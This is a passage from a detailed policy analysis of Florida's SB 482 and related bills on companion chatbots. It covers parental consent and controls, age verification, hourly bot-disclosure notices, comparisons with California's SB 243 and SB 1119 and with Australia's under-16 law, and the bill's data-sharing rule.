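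How broadly a bill should define "chatbot" depends on the duty it imposes. A law can reasonably require any chatbot that children are likely to use to avoid sexual replies to them, so a broad definition suits that duty. Parental consent is a heavier burden and fits better with products that companies design, market or configure for companionship, a test the Senate had already written for school tools. But SB 482 used the same definition for both duties, so when the Senate narrowed it in February, the change exempted some general-purpose assistants from the duty to keep sexual material away from minors as well as from the consent rule.

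## Giving parents control over a child's chatbot account

If a 15-year-old in Florida signed up for a companion chatbot app and gave her real age, SB 482 would bar the company from letting her have an account until a parent or guardian consented. One parent's consent appears to be enough, and the bill has no procedure for parents who disagree.

She might count as an account holder even if she skipped the sign-up page. The Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), the text that passed in March, includes anyone whom the platform recognizes by a "unique identifier", which could be a code stored on her phone. If she already had an account, she would need consent to keep it. But if her family had moved to Florida three months earlier, the rule would not yet apply to her, because the bill defines a resident as someone who has lived in the state for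 more than six of the previous 12 months.

*An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (Leek, 2026), the bill as filed, had nearly the same consent rule as the February rewrite and gave parents the same powers. The rewrite therefore changed the rule's requirements much less than it changed which products the rule covers.

### The five parental powers

Once the girl's mother consents, the company would have to let her mother:

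- receive copies of all her daughter's past and present conversations with the chatbot;
- limit how long her daughter can use it each day;
- choose the days and times when her daughter can use it;
- block contact between her daughter and other users of the platform; and
- receive "timely" alerts if her daughter tells the chatbot that she wants or intends to harm herself or someone else.

These powers would be the same for a child of 7 and a teenager of 17. A parent could block other people but not a particular character, so a mother who objected to one flirtatious character would have to limit her daughter's time on the whole app or close the account.

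The alert comes closest to what Megan Garcia said was missing when her son confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. His earlier messages would probably have triggered one, though his last, ambiguous message about coming home might not have. The bill does not define "timely" or require a person to review a message before an alert goes out. A company could therefore alert parents to every dark joke, and they might start to ignore the alerts.

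SB 482 also does not require the chatbot to tell the child where to get help. The Florida Bar's AI task force pointed out that California and New York require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A third Florida bill, Representative Hunschofsky's HB 659, would have required referrals to 988, the national crisis line. A referral reaches the child immediately, even if the parent who receives the alert may be asleep or at work. There was little reason to require only one of the two measures, since they work well together.

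### Ending the account

A child could ask the company to close her account without a parent's agreement, and the company would have five business days to do it. If a parent asked, the company would have ten. The text contains no explanation for the difference.

In some cases where no parent had consented, the company would have to close the account on its own. It would first give the account holder 90 days to dispute the termination, and the closure would go ahead unless she had "effectively" disputed it. The bill does not define an effective dispute or specify who judges it, so the company would presumably decide. The long delay makes sense for an adult whom the company has mistaken for a child, but it could give an actual child three more months on an app that she should not be using. The bill does not, however, prevent the company from suspending the account in the meantime.

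A parent who never consented to a child's account does not clearly have the right to request its termination, because the bill gives that right to the "consenting" parent. Florida's 2024 social media law, *Social media use for minors* (Florida Senate, 2024), from which SB 482 borrows its structure, gives the same right to a "confirmed" parent. A father who discovers his son's secret account could still tell the company his son's age, and if the company then kept the account open, it would be knowingly breaking the consent rule. But although he is the parent most likely to need a ten-day deadline, he would not have one to rely on.

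After closing an account, the company would have to permanently delete all personal information relating to it, unless state or federal law required otherwise. The bill does not define personal information, so it is unclear whether this includes the conversations. If it does, the deletion rule could prevent parents from getting the copies they are entitled to. A teenager who knew that her mother was about to ask for transcripts could close the account first, and the bill sets no deadline for supplying copies that would protect the mother's request. A bereaved family that closed an account too quickly might also lose its best evidence.

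### The duty to keep sexual material from minors

Whether or not a parent had consented, the company would have to take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from producing or sharing material harmful to minors, or from encouraging a child to do what such material depicts.

"Harmful" has a narrow meaning here. The bill takes its definition from another 2024 law, the Florida Senate's *Age verification for online access to materials harmful to minors* (2024). Material must pass all three parts of a test:

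- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, meaning an unhealthy interest in sex;
- it depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and
- it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors.

Instructions for suicide, drug use or making weapons do not meet this test, because they are not sexual. A chatbot's declaration of love to a 13-year-old also does not meet it if the language stays mild. The duty would not have covered the napalm recipe that Robb and Mann described, or the encouragement to self-harm that a Texas family alleged. This is a serious limitation, because the bill's supporters relied so much on the story of a boy's suicide.

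The test also judges material "as a whole", which suits a film or a magazine better than a conversation that lasts for months. A company could argue that a long fantasy story with a few explicit passages has literary value overall. The attorney general could reply that each message is a separate piece of material, and the bill does not settle the question.

Because the bill requires "reasonable measures," a company would not break the law every time a filter failed. Under the Senate's text, a company accused of a violation could show the Department of Legal Affairs that its controls follow recognized standards for managing AI risks. Its evidence could include conversation logs and records of how it detects signs of harm. This is a sensible standard for a technology whose output nobody can fully predict, but it leaves the department to decide how many failures amount to a violation.

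### What happens if a child lies about her age

Everything so far assumes that the girl gave her real age. If she enters a birth date that makes her 19, the company may treat her as an adult and never ask her mother for consent. Her account would then lack the limits, the alerts and the measures against sexual material. SB 482 requires consent but does not prescribe how to check a user's age or confirm that the person consenting is the child's parent. The girl could also give her real age, then pose as her mother and consent from a second email address.

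The termination duty does little to close this gap. It applies only if the company already "treats or categorizes" the account as a minor's to target content or advertising, and no parent has consented. A company that sells subscriptions and shows everyone the same product might never categorize users this way. The 2024 social media law is stricter because it requires platforms to end all accounts held by children under 14, "including" those they have categorized this way. SB 482 replaces "including" with "if", which makes the categorization a condition of the duty.

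The condition could even discourage companies from identifying children. If a company predicts which users are under 18 so that it can give them a milder version of its chatbot, that might count as targeting content, and the company would then have to get consent for all those accounts or begin closing them. A company that made no predictions would avoid this duty. The Senate could have prevented the problem by excluding safety measures from the definition of "targeting".

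The general ban on accounts without consent has no such condition, so the gap is only partial. If a user types that she is in ninth grade and the company ignores it, the attorney general could argue that the company acted recklessly. Under the Senate's text, a company that "willfully or knowingly disregarded" a user's age also loses the chance to correct the violation before a lawsuit. These provisions address companies that ignore what they know about a user's age, but they give other companies little reason to find out how old their users are.

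The Florida Bar's task force noticed the problem before the January hearing and suggested language from the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate. It would have required platforms to use a "reasonable age verification measure", such as government identification or another reliable method. But the task force proposed inserting the phrase after the word "consent", and a child who claims to be an adult never reaches the consent stage. Platforms need to check age when anyone opens an account. The Florida Senate did not adopt the suggestion.

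### SB 1344 and age verification

Burton's SB 1344, *An act relating to companion artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), would have required everyone who used a companion chatbot to have an account and prove their age. On 1 July 2026, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts until they had verified each user's age. A minor's account would have needed a link to a parent's account, and the company would have had to verify the parent's age too.

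| | SB 482 as passed by the Senate | SB 1344 | HB 659 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | No method prescribed | Mandatory for all users | Mandatory |
| Existing accounts | Minors need a parent's consent | Frozen until the user proves their age | Not addressed |
| Parental consent | Required | Required, through a linked account | Not specified |
| Parental controls | Five powers | Linked account only | Not specified |
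| Response to talk of self-harm | Alert to the parent | None | Referral to 988 |

SB 1344 would have made lying about age much harder, but it would have given parents little to do after they consented, because it didn't provide for transcripts, time limits or alerts. It was stricter than SB 482 on sexual content because it would have blocked minors from any companion chatbot that "suggests sexually explicit communication", without the three-part test.

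Even SB 1344 did not solve the problem of proving parenthood, because it called for "verifiable parental consent" without defining it. An age check on the person behind the linked account would show that the person is an adult, but an older brother or adult friend could also pass. A driver's license does not list the holder's children. Companies could ask for a birth certificate or custody papers, but many parents would reasonably refuse to send those to a chatbot company.

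Burton's narrower, purpose-based definition made universal checks easier to defend because most adults using general-purpose assistants would not have had to prove their age. Under SB 482's original definition, her checks could have required identification from almost everyone in Florida who uses ChatGPT.

Both bills with mandatory checks died in committee. Florida Senate records show that SB 1344 died in the Commerce and Tourism Committee, although the same committee had approved SB 482 unanimously. The Florida Senate's *HB 659* (2025) shows that Hunschofsky's bill died in a House subcommittee.

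### How accurate age checks are

Software that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face has improved quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests these products. NIST's *Innovatrics 003* defines a false positive as the software placing someone younger than the age limit at or above it. A false negative occurs when someone old enough fails the check.

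One of NIST's tests, Challenge 25, is named after the practice of asking shoppers who look under 25 for identification. In the first results, in May 2024, false positive rates for one type of photograph ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the best rate had fallen to 1.7% in a later round.

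Those figures are encouraging for a shop selling alcohol, but a chatbot company has the harder task of distinguishing a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. For ages 13 to 16, the products in the 2024 test were wrong by about 2.5 to 5.2 years on average, so many of them could easily have mistaken a 16-year-old for an adult. A company can reduce that risk by requiring an estimated age of at least 25, but it must then ask many people in their early twenties for identification. Adults already fail these checks fairly often. One product in the later results had a false negative rate of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males, the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded.

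On 20 January, the day before Florida's committee voted, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that predicts ChatGPT users' ages from their behavior. The system uses the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had an account. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the predictions are "not perfect". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, some adults were put in the version for teenagers and objected to giving up private information to get out of it.

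If OpenAI's system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult keeps the account but loses some features and sees less sensitive content. Under SB 482, the same mistake might start the 90-day process for closing the account. Lawmakers can tolerate more errors in a check that moves people to a safer version of a product than in one that shuts them out.

### The privacy cost of checking

Checking age requires information that many people would prefer not to share. OpenAI predicts users' ages without identity documents, but it does this by monitoring what they talk about and when. An adult who wants to correct a prediction must send a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the person's date of birth or an age prediction. This limits the damage a data breach could do, but users must trust both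 companies to keep their promises.

Florida already has legal limits that could replace some of that trust. Its law on anonymous age verification, which Florida Senate staff summarized for the January hearing, bars the outside company that performs the check from keeping identifying information after confirming a person's age or using it for anything else. SB 1344 would have applied that law's confidentiality rules to chatbot companies. SB 482 has no rules specifically about information from age checks, so a company that chose to collect driver's licenses could keep them, though the bill would restrict selling or disclosing them.

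SB 482 would probably have done best to require an age check only for products that companies design or market for companionship, and to apply the existing limits on keeping the data. This would still burden adults who use those products, but without any check, the consent rule works mainly for children who are honest about their age.

### What happened in Australia

Australia's experience shows that much depends on whether companies carry out the checks. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the law took effect, and about 1,000 of them again roughly three months later. It reported in *Early days, early insights* (2026) that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account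 fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

The most common explanation children gave for keeping their accounts, cited by 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or above, and 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age incorrectly. Using software to hide their location or getting a parent's help was less common.

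eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reported that some platforms also let children repeat the same age check until they passed. Retries can make a fairly accurate check unreliable. If a check wrongly passes one child in ten and each attempt is independent, about four in ten will pass within five attempts. Attempts with the same face are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a law that requires checks should still limit how often people can retry.

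The comparison with Florida is imperfect because Australia's law covers social media rather than chatbots, and parents cannot consent to an exception. Three months is also a short time to judge a law. But Australia had a regulator and legally required companies to take reasonable steps, and most children who had accounts before the law took effect still had one or had made a new one. SB 482 requires less of companies, so it would probably have missed many children too.

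### Reading a teenager's conversations

Giving parents transcripts is most justified when a child is in danger and nobody knows why. Sewell Setzer's therapist blamed social media. If his parents had read his chatbot conversations, they could have told the therapist what was happening. Alerts cannot fully replace transcripts, because a child may become dependent on a chatbot without mentioning self-harm.

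In their analysis of the April bill, Florida Senate staff cite a state law that gives parents a fundamental right to direct their child's upbringing, education and care. Under that law, nobody should withhold important information about a child's health or well-being from a parent while the child is in a school district's custody. Schools in Florida's grant program for AI tutoring must also choose a platform that gives parents access to students' conversations with the AI. Giving parents transcripts from companion chatbots would extend this approach to more personal conversations.

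But parental access can do more harm when the conversations are more personal. A 17-year-old might ask a chatbot about her sexuality, a pregnancy or her parents' divorce because she isn't ready to discuss it at home. SB 482 would let the consenting parent read all of these conversations. The bill covers "past" conversations, which include those from before the parent consented, when the teenager may have thought nobody else would see them. It does not require the company to warn her.

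The bill also has no exception for conversations about the parent. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot that his father beats him and asks what to do. If his father gave the consent, he could read the question. The boy might also write that he wants to hit back, and the company would then have to offer to notify his father. Either disclosure could expose the boy to retaliation.

An exception for such cases would be hard to write. The chatbot would have to recognize that a conversation concerned abuse, and some children would make false claims to keep their chats private. Withholding only the relevant passages might not protect the boy either, since his father could notice the missing part and ask about it. OpenAI avoids the problem because its parental controls let parents manage some settings but not read what their children write.

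Full access seems reasonable for younger children, who need less privacy and are less able to recognize bad advice. A better rule for older teenagers would alert parents to serious danger without giving them routine transcripts, and would let the company alert another trusted adult when the child has accused a parent. Some parents would miss warning signs under that rule. But a teenager who expects her parents to read everything may lie about her age or use another chatbot, and then her parents would learn nothing.

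### Whether parents would use the controls

It is uncertain how many Florida parents would use these powers, or how much safer their children would be if they did. Parents cannot control an app they do not know about. In eSafety's survey, the share of parents who were unaware that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after Australia's restrictions began. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. The survey cannot prove the law caused the increase, but children who keep using something they are not supposed to have may well become more secretive.

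Time limits also apply to only one platform at a time, so a child who reaches the limit on one app can open another. Australian children used messaging services and online games more often after the restrictions began, and the share using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Parents in Florida would have to find and set the controls on each chatbot separately, unless they used controls on the phone itself.

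SB 482 would also let companies leave the controls off until a parent turns them on. It requires a platform to "allow" parents to receive alerts, so a company could put the option in a settings menu that a parent never opens. But the bill requires the hourly reminder to minors to be on "by default". Requiring the same for the self-harm alert would have protected children whose parents consent and never look at the account after that.

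## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

SB 482 would require anyone who offers a chatbot to people in Florida to tell each user, at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour during it, that no human is replying. Most of the bill's chatbot rules concern minors, but this one would apply to users of every age.

Companion chatbot platforms would have to give minors a second notice on the same schedule. Under the Florida Senate's March text, it would remind the child to take a break and state that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". The bill does not specify whether one message can meet both requirements, but it probably could, since neither calls for a separate display.

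The general notice would reach some children whom the other rules miss. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 would see it, but not the reminder to take a break. A child who moved to Florida three months ago would also see it, because the notice requirement covers anyone who resides in the state, with no six-month minimum.

### What counts as a bot

The bill defines a bot as an "automated online software application" whose actions or posts come entirely, or almost entirely, from something other than a person. The definition does not mention AI or require a bot to sound human or remember users, so a shop's help window that picks its answers from a fixed list would qualify. The customer service exclusion would not change this, because it applies only to companion chatbots. Video game characters, theme park guides and school tutoring tools can likewise be exempt from the consent rule but still need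 the notice.

The burden is light for a shop's help chat, which would usually show a one-sentence notice only at the start, because few people spend more than an hour asking about a refund. The notice may also be more useful there than on a companion app, since customers can easily mistake a help bot with a human first name for an employee.

Services that mix people and software are harder to classify. If a bot transfers a customer to an employee, the duty stops, because the customer is no longer interacting with a bot. But a company could have an employee click "send" on every reply its AI drafts, then argue that the replies came from a person. The bill does not specify how much a human must contribute.

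The Senate made the notice requirement more workable in February. The bill as filed required a pop-up, defined as a visible notification on a computer, tablet or smartphone screen, so a smart speaker could not have complied. The later version also accepts any "other prominent notification" and lets the operator of a device without a screen inform the user in another way, presumably by voice.

The new wording may allow a permanent label, since a label that never leaves the screen is on display every hour. The bill would also let an accused operator show that it provides "persistent and conspicuous identity indicators". A permanent label would spare users the interruptions, but they may soon stop noticing it.

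The February version also exempts bots that only a business's employees use, for its internal operations, such as a bank's in-house assistant. Public chatbots are not exempt, so a freelancer who worked with one continuously for eight hours would get eight notices. Because the exemption is limited to a "business", it may not cover a county office or a public school that runs a bot for its own staff.

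### A conversation of two and a half hours

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot from 4:00 to 6:30 p.m. Florida's bill would require a notice at the start of the conversation and every hour after that, so she would get notices at 4:00, 5:00 and 6:00.

The timing of the notices is less certain if she takes a break, because the bill does not define "interaction". If she leaves for dinner at 5:10 and returns at 5:50, the company might treat her return as a new conversation and show a notice immediately, or treat it as the same one and wait until 6:00.

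This matters more for a teenager who chats in short bursts. She would get six notices over six ten-minute chats if each chat is a new interaction, but perhaps only one if the company treats her whole history with a character as a single interaction and counts only her chatting time. The Department of Legal Affairs could have settled the question by rule.

### California's SB 243

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It is the most complete alternative to Florida's notice rules because it requires both notices and a response to talk of suicide.

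An earlier version of California's law would have required a notice to every user at the start and at least every three hours, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), requires a notice to all users only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into believing it is human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and remind the minor, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

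SB 243's other main terms are:

- A companion chatbot may not engage with anyone unless its operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details.
- From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of referrals they made.
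- Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- Operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

The self-harm protocol covers adults, for whom SB 482 has nothing comparable. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a research review, describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and classed more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. A referral to a crisis line would at least have given the user another place to seek help, while an hourly notice would not have improved any of those replies.

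California has already voted to replace part of SB 243. On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed several laws on children's internet use, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, SB 1119, deletes all of SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminder. The reasonable-person notice, the self-harm protocol, the annual reports, the warning about suitability and the right to sue remain.

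Apparently, neither the old reminder nor the new one will apply in the first half of 2027. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets no separate starting date for deleting the old reminder, and California laws usually take effect in the January after signing. The replacement duties start on 1 July 2027.

The new law requires operators to give a notice in language suited to a child and repeat it "periodically during extended interactions", but it sets no interval. It relies more on time limits, which only a parent can change. By default, a child's session will end after one hour, and the child's total use of an operator's companion chatbots will stop at two hours a day.

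The table shows how the rules apply to the 15-year-old's conversation if the California companies know her age and nobody has changed the new default limits.

| Time | Florida's SB 482 | SB 243 before the change | California from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | Notice and break reminder | Must disclose that it is AI, at no set time | Must give notice that it is AI |
| 5:00 | Notice and break reminder | No timed reminder due | Session ends |
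| 6:00 | Notice and break reminder | No timed reminder due | No continuous session |
| 6:30 | She stops | She stops | No continuous session |

SB 243 sets such a long interval between timed reminders that the girl could talk for two and a half hours every day without ever receiving one. Florida's hourly rule is better on this point. Unlike California's new limit, however, a reminder leaves the child to decide whether to stop.

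### What the research can tell lawmakers

In a February 2026 commentary, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University reviewed the case for these reminders. They urged researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). Florida's senators were therefore choosing an interval without good evidence that any interval works. Several studies help predict what reminders might do, but they measured the effects of the chatbots themselves.

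A notice may correct a user's belief that a chatbot is human without changing how the user feels about it. People treat machines as human largely by reflex, in response to cues such as a name or a friendly tone, so a user can know that a character is software and still miss it when it is gone. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog, a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is unlikely to protect users from this tendency, and even a better-designed intervention may not overcome it. The post offers an informed opinion without measuring the effect of such notices.

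The theory behind a reminder also requires that seeing the chatbot as less human changes how it affects the user. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) set out to test a similar idea by randomly assigning people to chat with Replika or play a game. Its hypothesis was that people who wanted more social connection would see the chatbot as more human, and that this would increase its effect on their dealings with other people. The experiment compared the chatbot with a game, so it could not show whether a notice would interrupt that process.

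A month-long experiment gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot's personality matters most. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a 2025 paper, compared AI that sought a relationship with AI that did not. The relationship-seeking version had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ, so these effects are close to zero.

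People who discussed emotional issues with the AI for a month ended with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. If the subject matters more than the AI's personality, a notice that the chatbot is a machine may address the wrong problem. Participants also enjoyed the AI less over time but stayed attached to it, which is a better argument for suggesting a break.

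*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, supports the same conclusion. It surveyed 1,182 active users and questioned 439 of them (37.1%) again about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The low return rate is a limitation, though the analysis included a correction for dropouts. Unhappiness may also have led to the chatbot use rather than the reverse. If the finding is right, a reminder has to get users to put down the phone and see someone, and telling them again that the chatbot is artificial may not do that.

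A large company could test these notices directly and fairly easily. It could randomly assign users to no notice, an opening notice, an hourly statement that the chatbot is not human or an hourly suggestion to take a break, then compare the groups' time on the app, attachment and mood over several months. SB 482 would not require this. California's SB 1119 will require operators to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Those tests are useful, but they do not establish whether the features make anyone safer.

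### Whether reminders can hurt

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think mandatory reminders could make some users worse off. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports Laestadius's warning that reminders shouldn't be expected to do much to protect people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". Those users already know they are talking to a machine. Reminding someone who came to the chatbot out of loneliness that nobody is there could make them lonelier.

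The danger probably depends on the conversation. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, the two researchers expect less harm when the subject is less emotional. Campos-Castillo also pointed to a young person who died by suicide, whose final message expressed a desire to join the chatbot "in its reality". One message cannot show that reminders cause suicides, but it does show that a person can feel that a character belongs to a different reality and still want to be with it. A notice that the chatbot is not human would not necessarily weaken that attachment.

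Supporters of reminders can reply that the notice should be repeated because users who know they are talking to a machine may become less conscious of it as the conversation goes on. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, supporting a related California bill, argued that many chatbots create an immersive conversation that becomes hard to distinguish from one with a human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026).

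Not reminding users may also harm them. *Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 article, argues that simulated empathy, excessive validation and humanlike design may gradually change how people see themselves and where they look for support. It acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are still hypotheses. It also cites studies in several countries that link attachment to chatbots with feeling supported and less lonely, so a reminder that weakened an attachment might reduce some of the comfort as well as the risk.

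Neither side has measured what happens when the notice appears. The objection is more persuasive against a fixed schedule than against reminders in general. Suppose the 15-year-old writes at 4:59 that she wants to die. SB 482 would require the app to tell her at 5:00 that it is not human and that she should take a break, but would not require it to give her a crisis line's number. The bill prescribes the notice's content but not its wording, so a company could add the number and phrase the notice more kindly, but it could not delay the notice past 5:00. The Senate could have avoided the worst cases by letting the app replace a scheduled reminder with a crisis referral.

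### A clock or a test of confusion

California's reasonable-person test avoids pointless notices, such as hourly reminders that a chess program is not a person. But the test is hard to apply, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how. The law firm suggests that companies may want to disclose anyway because of the risk of lawsuits. If most do, the test will prevent few notices.

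The test also fits companion apps badly. An adult who downloads an app that advertises AI friends is not misled about what it is, however attached he later becomes. Lonely users may therefore get no notice, which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would welcome but which would disappoint anyone who expected the law to reduce dependence. A young child, by contrast, may believe that a character is real even if it would not fool the reasonable person.

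Florida's fixed schedule is easier to follow and to check. An investigator could open an app, wait an hour and see whether the notice appears, without deciding what anyone believed. But the same schedule applies to a coding assistant and an artificial girlfriend. An opening notice from every bot that people could mistake for a human is easy to justify, since it adds little burden and people have an interest in knowing who is answering them. The hourly break reminder for minors is a reasonable guess while the evidence is thin. Hourly notices to adults who already know they are talking to a machine are the hardest to justify, and a permanent label would give them the same information.

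Any notice will be less convincing if the chatbot claims to be a real person, as many of Character.AI's characters did. SB 482 would let a character make that claim a minute after the hourly notice. California's SB 1119 will require reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from telling children that the chatbots are human, conscious or capable of emotion, or discouraging children from taking breaks. Florida's bill needed a similar rule, at least for minors, because a child who is fond of a character may well believe the character over a pop-up.

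## Protecting personal data and giving effect to the other listed rights

The list of rights that gives SB 482 its name would have had little legal force of its own. The list's closing clause rules out any "new or independent rights" and lets people exercise the listed ones only "in accordance with existing law". Anyone suing a company for violating the list would therefore have had to rely on another law or another section of the bill.

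The bill as filed listed nine rights. In February the Senate added three, on copyrighted characters and living people, and changed the holders of the rights from "Floridians" to "residents". This change excludes recent arrivals, but they would lose no legal protection because the list adds nothing to existing law.

### What gives each right its force

The table compares the list of rights that the Florida Senate passed with the rest of the bill and with existing law. The last three rights were added in February.

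| Listed right | Source of its force | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to improve one's own life and other people's | None | Nobody has a matching duty |
| Supervise and limit one's children's use of AI | This bill | Covers only companion chatbots and school tools |
| Know whether one is talking to a human or to AI | This bill | Exempts bots that only a business's employees use, for its internal operations |
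| Know whether AI companies collect personal or biometric data, and expect them to protect and deidentify it | This bill, in part | No section requires companies to tell people what they collect |
| Sue over commercial use of an AI-made likeness | This bill and existing law | Commercial uses only |
| Have the law's protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking | Existing law | None added |
| Have the law's protection from crimes involving altered sexual images | Existing law | None added |
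| Know whether a political ad used AI | Existing law, in part | Covers only some deceptive ads |
| Sue over AI-made defamation | Existing law | None added |
| Stop a companion chatbot from playing a copyrighted character | Federal copyright law, at most | Only the copyright's owner could sue |
| Stop a companion chatbot from playing a living person | Likeness law, at most | Commercial uses only |
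| Stop generative AI from using a copyrighted character | Federal copyright law, at most | Only the copyright's owner could sue |

The rights concerning crime restate existing law. Fraud is already illegal when it is committed with a chatbot, and Florida already makes it a crime to use certain altered sexual images of identifiable people. The Florida Bar's AI task force pointed out that the bill does not treat those crimes as violations of FDUTPA, the state's consumer protection law. The attorney general would therefore gain no new way to pursue a company whose software made the images.

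The Senate added no section to enforce the February additions, though they look stronger because each is a right to "prevent" something. Sewell Setzer talked to a chatbot playing the character Daenerys Targaryen. Copyright law might have let the character's owner object to the chatbot, but it would not have helped Setzer's mother. The Legislature could not easily have changed that, because federal law generally bars states from creating their own equivalents of copyright.

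Florida had more room to act on chatbots that imitate living people. It could have required companion platforms to get a person's written consent before offering a chatbot in that person's name. Instead, someone who found a chatbot imitating them would have to rely on the state's likeness law and argue that a private conversation with a paying user is a public, commercial use.

### Labels on political ads

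The right to know whether a political ad used AI is much broader than the law behind it. Florida's 2024 statute on political advertising, the Florida Senate's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024), requires a disclaimer only if all of these are true:

- generative AI made at least part of the content;
- the content appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen; and
- whoever created it intended to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue.

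A campaign could therefore show an unlabeled AI-made image of a crowd cheering for its own candidate. An accused campaign can also use the intent requirement as a defense by saying it meant the image as a joke.

When the law applies, the disclaimer on a television ad must stay readable throughout and take up at least 4% of the picture's height. A spoken disclaimer must last at least three seconds. Anyone who pays for, sponsors or approves an ad without the required disclaimer commits a misdemeanor. Anyone can also complain to the Florida Elections Commission, which can generally fine violators up to $2,500 per count, according to Florida Senate staff.

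The required wording states only that the ad was made at least partly with generative AI. Amy Keith of Common Cause Florida, a group that campaigns on voting and government ethics, objected that it "doesn't say that the information is false", Orlando Weekly reported. Viewers cannot tell from the label whether AI was used to draw the background or to fabricate the whole event.

State laws had not stopped campaigns from running unlabeled AI ads in the 2026 midterms (Goldin, 2026, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*). In Florida, former state representative Mike Beltran sued a political committee, accusing it of forging an image of him and omitting the AI disclaimer (Axelbank, 2026, *Mike Beltran sues political group over doctored campaign image*). SB 482 would not have changed the disclaimer, which ads need it or the penalties. The right it listed might have misled voters into thinking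 that an ad without a label contains no AI.

### The data rule

The bill's data rule does create a new duty. An "artificial intelligence technology company" could not sell or disclose its users' personal information unless it first deidentified the information so that nobody could reasonably link it to a person or a person's device.

The rule is most useful for companion chatbots. People tell these products about their health, their marriages and their fears, and an advertiser or insurer might pay for that information. But in both texts, the definition of an AI technology company includes any business or organization that develops AI, collects data for AI products or "implements" AI technology. The last group includes a dentist who uses AI to schedule appointments and a bank that uses it to detect fraud.

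Suppose a furniture shop in Tampa adds an AI help tool to its website, and a woman in Miami orders a lamp. The shop gives her name and address to a courier. Under the Florida Senate's filed text:

1. The shop is an AI technology company because it implements AI.
2. The woman is a user because she lives in Florida and visited a website. She need not have opened the help tool.
3. Her name and address are personal information on any ordinary reading.
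4. Giving them to the courier discloses them.
5. The shop cannot deidentify them, because the courier needs to know where to take the lamp.

The shop would therefore break the law by delivering her order. Her consent would not change this, because the rule has no exception for it. The same would be true if the shop sent her card details to a payment company or displayed a product review under her name.

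A court would probably try to avoid this result, perhaps by treating the courier as part of the shop's operations. The attorney general would also have little reason to sue over a lamp delivery. But if almost every online business broke the rule, companies would depend on the attorney general's restraint and would find it hard to know which disclosures were safe.

The rule also conflicts with the bill's requirement that companion chatbot platforms give a consenting parent copies of a child's conversations, which are full of personal information about the child. Courts usually let a specific duty override a general ban, so parents would probably still get the copies, but an explicit exception would have removed the doubt.

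Associated Industries of Florida (AIF), the business lobby that took no side in January, opposed the bill a month later. AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from February 18, 2026* (2026) lists "overbroad scope" and "duplicative compliance requirements" among its complaints. AIF did not tie either complaint to a particular section, but both apply to the data rule.

### The exception for federal law

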